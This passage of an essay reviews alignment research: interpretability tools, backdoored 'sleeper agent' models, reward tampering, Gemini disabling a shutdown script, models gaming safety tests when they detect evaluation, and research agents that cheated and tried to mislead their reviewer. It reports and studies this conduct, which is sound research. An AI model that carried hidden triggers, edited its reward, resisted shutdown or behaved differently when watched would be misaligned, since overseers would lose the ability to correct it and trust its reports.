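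The penalty can also produce features the network doesn't have. Suppose a network represents "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a red square is (1, 1). An autoencoder with only these two features needs two nonzero entries for a red square. Adding a separate "red square" feature reduces that to one, which improves the autoencoder's score if red squares are common. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that real autoencoders do merge related concepts, and also split single concepts into several features.

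Two good microscopes will show the same membrane around a cell, but teams that mapped the features of the same AI system got different results, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the mapping method, sparse autoencoders, on artificial data with known features and found that it recovered only 9% of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a possible remedy, which is to retrain a language model so that its activations have only one sparse description. But that changes the network instead of explaining the one that ordinary training produced.

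Cell theory succeeded partly because living things consist of distinct units. Nobody has shown that neural networks are made of comparable units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no general theorem establishes that the features researchers recover are unique or complete.

### What Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most ambitious attempt to trace circuits in a commercial language model is by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in four steps:

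1. They trained a *replacement model*, which imitates the original but uses 30 million more readable features in place of its neurons.
2. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.
3. They removed the least important parts of the graph and grouped related features by hand.
4. They suppressed or activated some of those features in the original model and checked whether its answer changed as the graph predicted.

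In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

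In another experiment, the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the second line with "habit" instead. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only successes. Even in those cases, they explained only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model they studied in place of the original reproduces it imperfectly, and copies its attention steps without explaining them. The researchers also warn against taking the comparison with cells too literally, because cells are well defined and features are still a fuzzy idea.

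The experiments on the original model are still good evidence for the second claim in *Zoom In*, because their predictions could have failed. But they tested only particular circuits, so they don't show that the rest of the model is equally readable.

### When a simple probe did better

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model really uses, they ought to help with practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful user requests to an AI system, and published the results in March 2025.

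They compared the autoencoders with a *linear probe*, one of the simplest tools available. A probe learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation, so that the weighted sum is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts to Google's Gemma 2 model and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some of which used new tricks for getting past a model's safety training. The tests also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

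The team expected the autoencoders to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that used only a few clean concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. But the probe was nearly perfect, scoring a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training data. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap between the best single feature and the probe.

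The autoencoders had also discarded useful information. The team trained another probe on the original autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored only about 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the real activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones.

The autoencoders did help find a flaw in the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two sets, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the flaw before the final comparison, which probably helped the probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study of many datasets, found that simpler methods could also catch such flaws, and that adding autoencoders to a collection of ordinary detectors brought no consistent improvement.

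Smith and colleagues didn't treat one failure as decisive, because "harmful intent" may be a vague mixture of concepts that even a perfect autoencoder would not isolate. They were more worried that so much work had produced so few clear successes, and they gave further research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) adds that both good and bad results call for caution, because studies differ too much in design to compare easily.

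### The pragmatic turn

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, and seven colleagues announced a broader change. They had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Instead, they would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on which they could measure progress now, and try the simplest methods first.

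Their main example came from Anthropic, which ran its usual alignment tests before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and saw the rate of misbehaviour fall to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team compared the activations for a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders didn't work any better, and the team needed only a very partial understanding of the model.

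Another investigation hardly looked inside the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Nanda and colleagues read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task first. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Looking for a self-preservation circuit instead might have taken months.

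Nanda and colleagues still value autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to detect. A thermometer is a cheap and reliable way to detect a fever, but no one could have discovered bacteria with it. The pragmatic approach gives researchers much better feedback, but it may also steer them towards problems they have already recognised.

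### Is there a compact mechanism to find?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the search for mechanisms is mistaken because networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce the behaviour of the whole. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule, and psychologists explain decisions without tracing every neuron.

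They also argue that an advanced model probably can't be compressed into an explanation a person can keep in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. If that much compression were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. Leaving out unusual cases would shorten the explanation, but those cases are often the dangerous ones.

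They also list methods that disappointed researchers. In a 2021 study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning when researchers tested it on one set of sentences, but a different meaning when they tried another set. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of its Chinchilla model that handled one task, and those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Failures like these would count against the claims in *Zoom In*.

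The compression argument is weaker than it looks because researchers don't need one explanation for everything. Biologists can explain how blood carries oxygen without explaining the whole animal, and Lindsey and colleagues explained single answers from a model. But for safety, what an explanation omits matters. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

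Olah and colleagues had already replied to pessimists by noting that microscopes were neglected for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published his drawings, including the first picture of a cell. This fairly answers complaints about slow progress but not the complaint about complexity, because many neglected instruments never led to anything. Hooke had also identified a unit, the cell, whereas interpretability researchers still disagree about what their units are.

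Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons and use them to monitor and change a model's behaviour. The success of probes and the Sonnet 4.5 experiment supports this approach. But that success doesn't rule out an underlying mechanism, just as accurate weather forecasts don't show that air has no molecules.

### New evidence in 2026

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, which translates activations into ordinary language (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One model describes a set of activations in words, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description. In tests on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, AI agents with this tool were better at finding what was wrong than agents with other tools. Dubach, in *What Claude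 Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that for 26% of problems in a programming benchmark, the descriptions mentioned being tested, compared with less than 1% for real conversations.

These descriptions are easy to read, but the model that writes them is a network that nobody fully understands. A description can also help rebuild the activations even if some of its details are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used independent methods to check what they found in real models.

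In July, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a result modelled on neuroscience. According to *global workspace* theory, the brain makes a small amount of information available to many of its systems at once, and this is the information a person can report. Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions in Claude's activations that make it more likely to say particular words. They found that these directions also had other properties the theory describes, although they had not selected the directions for these properties. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a question about the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. The concept "France" became active, although it appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "China", the model answered accordingly.

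This is better evidence than a list of resemblances because the analogy led to predictions that the researchers could test. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, found several close similarities to the human workspace but also described their limits and proposed more tests. The method may miss processing that the model can't easily put into words.

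In October, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He now thinks the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. *Zoom In* had ruled out this kind of shared feature.

Cammarata blames hard-to-interpret neurons on faults in the network's design, and says weak tools made those faults look worse. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He says 99–100% of them are in a version with later design improvements but the same size and training data. If he is right, networks may have natural units after all, and researchers spent years training autoencoders to separate features that were mostly separate already.

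Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks it is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Counting neurons as interpretable is also a problem, because careful researchers had already studied the cat and car neuron and, according to Cammarata, misunderstood it. A better test would be to predict how a neuron will respond to images it has not been shown. This neuron, for example, should respond to a V shape that belongs to neither a cat nor a car.

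### Model organisms of misalignment

Alignment researchers have borrowed a second idea from biology, the model organism. Medical researchers use mice for experiments they can't run on people. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (August 2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed deliberately training AI systems, often small ones, to misbehave so that researchers can study them. They wrote that there was hardly any strong evidence for the failures that worried them most, such as a system that deceives the people training it. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compares the work to giving mice a disease to study it.

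Hubinger discussed two early examples on the AXRP podcast, in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). *Sleeper Agents* trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour from the larger models. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* rewarded a model for simple kinds of gaming, such as flattering the user, and then gave it a chance to edit the code that calculated its own reward. The model did so 45 times in 32,768 attempts, without having been trained to.

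These experiments address different questions. *Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can fail to remove deception, but not that ordinary training would produce it. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* gives some evidence about how bad behaviour might arise, though in a setting that researchers had built to encourage it. A reader who commented on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* thought that we learn little from experiments in which researchers spoon-feed the misbehaviour to the model. This seems too strong for *Sleeper Agents*, because we can't assume that a treatment that fails on an artificial case will work on a natural one. It is much less safe to infer that a treatment that works on an artificial case will also work on a natural one. For example, many treatments that helped mice bred to develop the brain plaques of Alzheimer's disease did nothing for patients.

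Mice, like the geneticists' fruit flies, are useful because they share inherited mechanisms with other animals. A model organism of misalignment may have the same design and early training as a commercial model, but it acquired its misbehaviour in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues found a case where this mattered. They examined a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. Its training included exploiting some of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. It had only been given written descriptions of others, such as one that favoured telling people to call the emergency services when the conversation turned to the law.

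Researchers found that features for the scoring system's biases were active in every conversation they examined. In one test, suppressing these features cut the share of answers that mentioned the emergency services from 42% to 6%. The chocolate habit depended more on separate pathways that seemed to result directly from training. Suppressing the same features still changed that answer, so the two mechanisms overlapped. But a tool that detects a habit researchers trained directly could miss one that a model developed by generalising.

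Nanda and colleagues worry that people who study model organisms will end up investigating quirks that don't generalise. They still see a use for model organisms because, unlike with an ordinary model, the researchers who built in a hidden goal know the right answer and can check whether others find it.

The best evidence that a finding carries over is seeing it in a system that nobody trained to show it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested, without being deliberately trained to, and Lindsey's team could change its behaviour by intervening on that recognition. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes another case in an ordinary version of Claude, which gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

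Naturally occurring cases need investigation too, since Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown turned out to be confusion. A sensible approach is to test a tool first on a model with a known fault, then use it to make predictions about an ordinary model and check them by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed much of this pattern. However, this approach only tests today's models, and more capable ones may hide their faults in ways that no existing model does.

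## Can alignment be won the way machine learning won its benchmarks?

Machine learning researchers could improve on AlexNet without knowing how it recognised a dog, because they could use a score to check whether a change had helped. Researchers in four alignment agendas try to get the same advantage by choosing something they can measure, such as people's preferences or the results of a safety test, and training AI systems to do better on it.

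### Learning from human feedback

A video game supplies its own score, but most tasks don't. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind found a way to learn a score from people, and tried it on Atari games and simulated robots. They showed a person two short clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to give each clip a number r that predicted these choices:

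chance of preferring clip A to clip B = 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The program was then trained to earn high scores from the reward model, while people compared new clips to keep the reward model accurate. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

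The method transferred well to language models. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Learning from human preferences requires a person who can tell which of two results is better. That is easy for a backflip, but human judgment already failed in one of the 2017 experiments. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball instead learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was holding the ball. People who compare two long computer programs or two research reports can also choose the one that only looks better.

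More training can make the problem worse. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they trained a language model to score highly on a small reward model, its score from that model kept rising, but its score from the large one rose and then fell.

### Debate

DeepMind's Go programs became better than any person by playing against themselves. Nobody had to judge their individual moves, because the rules determine who wins. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems in a similar way, by having them debate each other, with a person choosing the winner. The debate might help the judge reach the right answer to a question too hard for them to answer alone.

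They also drew on *interactive proofs*, from theoretical computer science, in which a checker with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover that may be lying. With well-chosen questions, the checker can verify answers it could not have worked out itself.

A chess problem shows how debate could do something similar. Suppose the question is whether White can force checkmate within 20 moves, counting both sides' moves, and there are 10 possible moves at each turn. That makes 10²⁰ lines of play, far too many for the judge to examine.

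1. One debater claims that White can force checkmate, and the other denies it.
2. The first debater chooses White's moves and the second chooses Black's, so together they produce one line of play.
3. The judge looks at the final position and checks whether it is checkmate.
4. If the claim is true, the first debater has a good reply to everything Black tries. If it is false, the second debater can always escape.

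With perfect debaters, the judge gets the right answer by checking a single line. The general result concerns judges limited to *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps they can take grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can answer questions in the class P. A judge who can also check an expert's written proof can confirm the true answers to questions in NP. A judge of a debate between perfect debaters can answer any question in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists have long believed that PSPACE is far larger than P or NP.

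The argument assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never misjudges the last step. Irving and colleagues ran a first test with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a program given only six pixels of each picture, identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the judge identified 88.9%.

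Tests of debate with language models have given mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one. That year, a Google DeepMind team tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but when the judge could see everything, it wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. The second finding matters for alignment because a system more capable than its judges would reason better than they do, even when they have the same information.

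Long arguments cause another difficulty. Suppose a dishonest debater presents 100 plausible steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can find the error. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but has nothing specific to show the judge. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, after watching people debate physics questions.

Irving, now at the UK's AI Security Institute, and his colleagues raise a further objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). Debate works best on deductive arguments, which a single bad step is enough to refute. The case that an AI system is safe is more likely to rest on many uncertain studies with shared weaknesses. Imagine ten studies that would each miss a dangerous system half the time. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 1,000 cases. If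 they all make the same mistaken assumption, all ten could miss it half the time. A judge who checked each study separately would not notice that their errors were linked.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a small version of the problem that they could test immediately. In December 2023 they put a weak model in the place of the human supervisor and used its imperfect answers to train a stronger model. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

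PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score)/(ceiling − weak supervisor's score),

where the ceiling is the score of the strong model when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 84%, the PGR is 24/30, or 0.8. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

A student can beat its supervisor because it may already have learned the relevant concept from its general training. If the supervisor mislabels some reviews at random, for example, the student can still learn that the task is to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. But if the supervisor always labels sarcastic praise as favourable, the student may learn to do the same.

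The early results depended heavily on the task. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, Burns and colleagues recovered nearly 80% of the gap on standard language tasks, using a method that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. They usually recovered only about 10% on predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what companies need.

Because PGR is a single number, AI agents can try to raise it without much help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this job to nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model with half a billion parameters supervised a student with four billion, and the task was again to predict preferences between chatbot answers. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

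One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, compares the supervisor's labels with the strong model's predictions before training. It estimates where the supervisor is likely to be wrong, corrects those labels and trains the strong model on the result. When the researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they did a poor job of eliciting the model's predictions. The agents' best method did carry over from chat to mathematics and programming, but another promising one worked only for mathematics.

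The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they could ignore the supervisor. On the programming task, they ran the code. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat at, but had not predicted any of these tricks.

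A more basic limitation of PGR is that researchers can calculate it only if they know the correct answers, and nobody will have all the correct answers for a system that is better than every human expert. The small version may also be too easy, because today's models learn from text in which people have already done many of these tasks well. No such text exists for tasks that no person can do.

### Automated alignment research

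Wen and two other researchers have since extended the approach from one problem to ten. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on models with about two to seven billion parameters. The failures were:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- obeying a harmful request disguised by a jailbreak
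- following instructions hidden in a document or web page
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- *reward hacking*, or exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- hiding uncertainty.

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip and saw how the trained model scored on three to five benchmarks. They could read one another's results but couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

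For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the method had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of only 20%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

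The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. The leading methods also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then tested models trained with selected methods in Petri, a program that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better in almost every case.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after about six hours of work on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score and the human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

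The comparison favours the agents because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't try it and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say it isn't a direct contest. Even so, agents that cost about $4 an hour found useful methods, and starting them from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The agents mostly stayed close to the published literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach from 2023. In a separate trial, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged novel. In the Petri conversations, the resulting method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. So copying was a reasonable strategy for the agents, though not always the best.

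The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In eight, they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39, but warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A human reviewer might not catch every case. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes similar work at Arcadia Impact, reports that a researcher who knew the task well missed an agent gaming its metric.

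The word "well-characterized" in the title excludes much of what worries alignment researchers. It excludes failures that nobody has noticed yet, since there is no benchmark for them, and failures too rare to show up in a test of practical size. It excludes problems that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because the research agents can't try hundreds of fixes for a fault that takes a week to observe. It also excludes research that people can't reliably judge, such as finding out what information a model has but leaves out of its answers. Even for the ten failures studied, nobody has tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

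### When a high score stops being good evidence

A benchmark is useful when raising the score requires doing the task. This was largely true of ImageNet, where a program without access to the correct labels had to recognise the objects or find a pattern that correlated with them. AlexNet also could not detect that it was in a contest and behave differently.

Alignment tests lose this protection as models become more capable. A test can measure whether a model behaves honestly while researchers are scoring it, but researchers want to know whether it will be honest when they aren't. A model whose goal is a high score and a model whose goal is honesty could give identical answers throughout the test.

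Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They gave two copies of each version opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents. One copy learned that the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

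In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could finish its task only by using it. These are the shares of trials in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader in both cases, even though this went against what it had learned about OpenAI's leaders. An ordinary honesty test might have missed this, because a model that expects the grader to reward honesty would usually keep its promise.

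Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose tendencies they already knew. One had learned to cheat on tests, and the grader's supposed preferences shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The o3 results don't describe the version OpenAI released, which had safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. But they show how rewarding good scores in training can produce a model that pursues the scores themselves. Further training might not fix this, because the model could learn more about what the grader rewards.

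Models are also getting better at recognising tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In November 2026, cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* highlighted a figure Anthropic had published for Claude Mythos 5.2. Judging by the model's internal activity, suspicion of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit conversations, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse. Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

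A quick experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of trials, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of trials without it and 53% with it. The experiment covered only one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

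Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six handled these situations less well in OpenAI's tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its performance substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The models that did worst in tests relative to real use were often the ones that guessed the purpose wrongly. Researchers therefore can't correct test scores by subtracting a fixed amount for good behaviour under observation.

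### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Even if a model weren't trying to please anyone, a safety benchmark might be measuring its general capability instead of its safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then compared it with scores on safety benchmarks across dozens of models. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two scores ranked the models in the same order, and −100% that they ranked them in the opposite order. For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of about 82%.

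| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning votes from users | 62% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

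So a company could raise its score on several of these benchmarks just by training a more capable model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*. The benchmarks based on human preferences matter especially for training on human feedback, because people like competent answers as well as considerate ones.

A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. Avoiding misconceptions, for example, is useful even if more capable models do it anyway. The negative correlations are more worrying, since they suggest that greater capability alone won't solve those problems and may make them worse. Ren and colleagues also found that intuition poorly predicted which benchmarks would correlate with capability, and recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation.

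Later studies have found other problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on one version of BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

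Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked at tests for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what agents did and label each as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 score is

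2 × 0.527 × 1/(0.527 + 1) = 0.69,

which beats five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested, although the program can't tell safe from unsafe at all. A different score, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, avoids this flaw.

Wang and colleagues also ran into a problem with small samples. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks. The pattern disappeared when they had results for 18 models. Many faults in benchmarks can be fixed by choosing a better formula or testing more models. A better formula won't help, however, if the model behaves differently during the test.

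### The case for working on what can be measured

Supporters of this research can fairly answer that it has already produced useful results. Human feedback turned programs that only continued a text into assistants that usually follow instructions. Chen and colleagues' agents found methods that worked on larger models and that later researchers can reuse and combine. In a further trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version scored 65% on alignment, close to the 72% of the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The score covered only the same ten failures, but those failures affect people who use AI now.

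Other kinds of engineering have also become safer this way, as people fixed one known fault after another. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and found a large body of practical work that extends ordinary safety engineering to current AI systems.

Current models are the best evidence we have about future ones. They may differ from a superintelligent system in important ways, but so may the ideal reasoners that theorists study, and nobody can experiment on those. Theorists had long warned that a trained system might pursue its reward instead of its designers' goals, but it took an experiment on a real model to show this tendency growing during training. It took another to show that models can do worse in safety tests than in real use.

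Waiting for a better theory also has a downside, because companies will keep building more capable systems in the meantime. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that alignment might need a lot of work in a short time, and that human researchers are slow and few. Automating the measurable part would leave them more time for the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he adds that automated experiments could help directly with the harder part by testing and improving methods such as debate, ways of detecting deception, and predictions of how training carries over to new situations.

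Bowkis and colleagues accept that AI agents may help, but doubt that trial and error can correct the most serious mistakes, because researchers who wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe might find out only through a catastrophe. AI agents could also make mistakes harder to find, since training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice.

How much this objection matters depends on the kind of failure. If a fault shows up in ordinary use while models are still too weak to do great harm, researchers can measure it, train against it and see whether complaints fall. Jailbreaks and sycophancy are like this, so there is little reason to wait for a theory before working on them. But if a capable model would hide a fault whenever it suspected a test, we would expect good scores whether or not it had the fault, so another hundred would be very little evidence that the fault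 was absent.

Better tests can narrow this gap. Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader instead of asking it about its motives, and Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to track how far test results differ from behavior in real use. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations. Agents can't yet take over evaluation design by raising a score, because scoring an evaluation requires models already known to be safe or unsafe, and so far those are mainly model organisms.

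## Does alignment favour problems that resemble solved ones?

Raising the score on an existing safety benchmark produces a result within days, while trying to design a test that a deceptive model can't game may produce nothing for a year. Grants and jobs usually go to people with results, so a field can drift towards problems that give quick results without anybody deciding that those problems matter most. Several large studies have looked for this drift in other sciences.

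### Safe and risky choices

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) examines how biomedical researchers choose what to study. It uses about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a US database of medical research, and treats any two chemicals in the same paper as linked. A paper could repeat a published link, link two known chemicals for the first time, or introduce a chemical new to the database.

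Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed from year to year, even though the ratio of untried links to known ones rose from 22 to 1 in 1983 to 188 to 1 in 2008.

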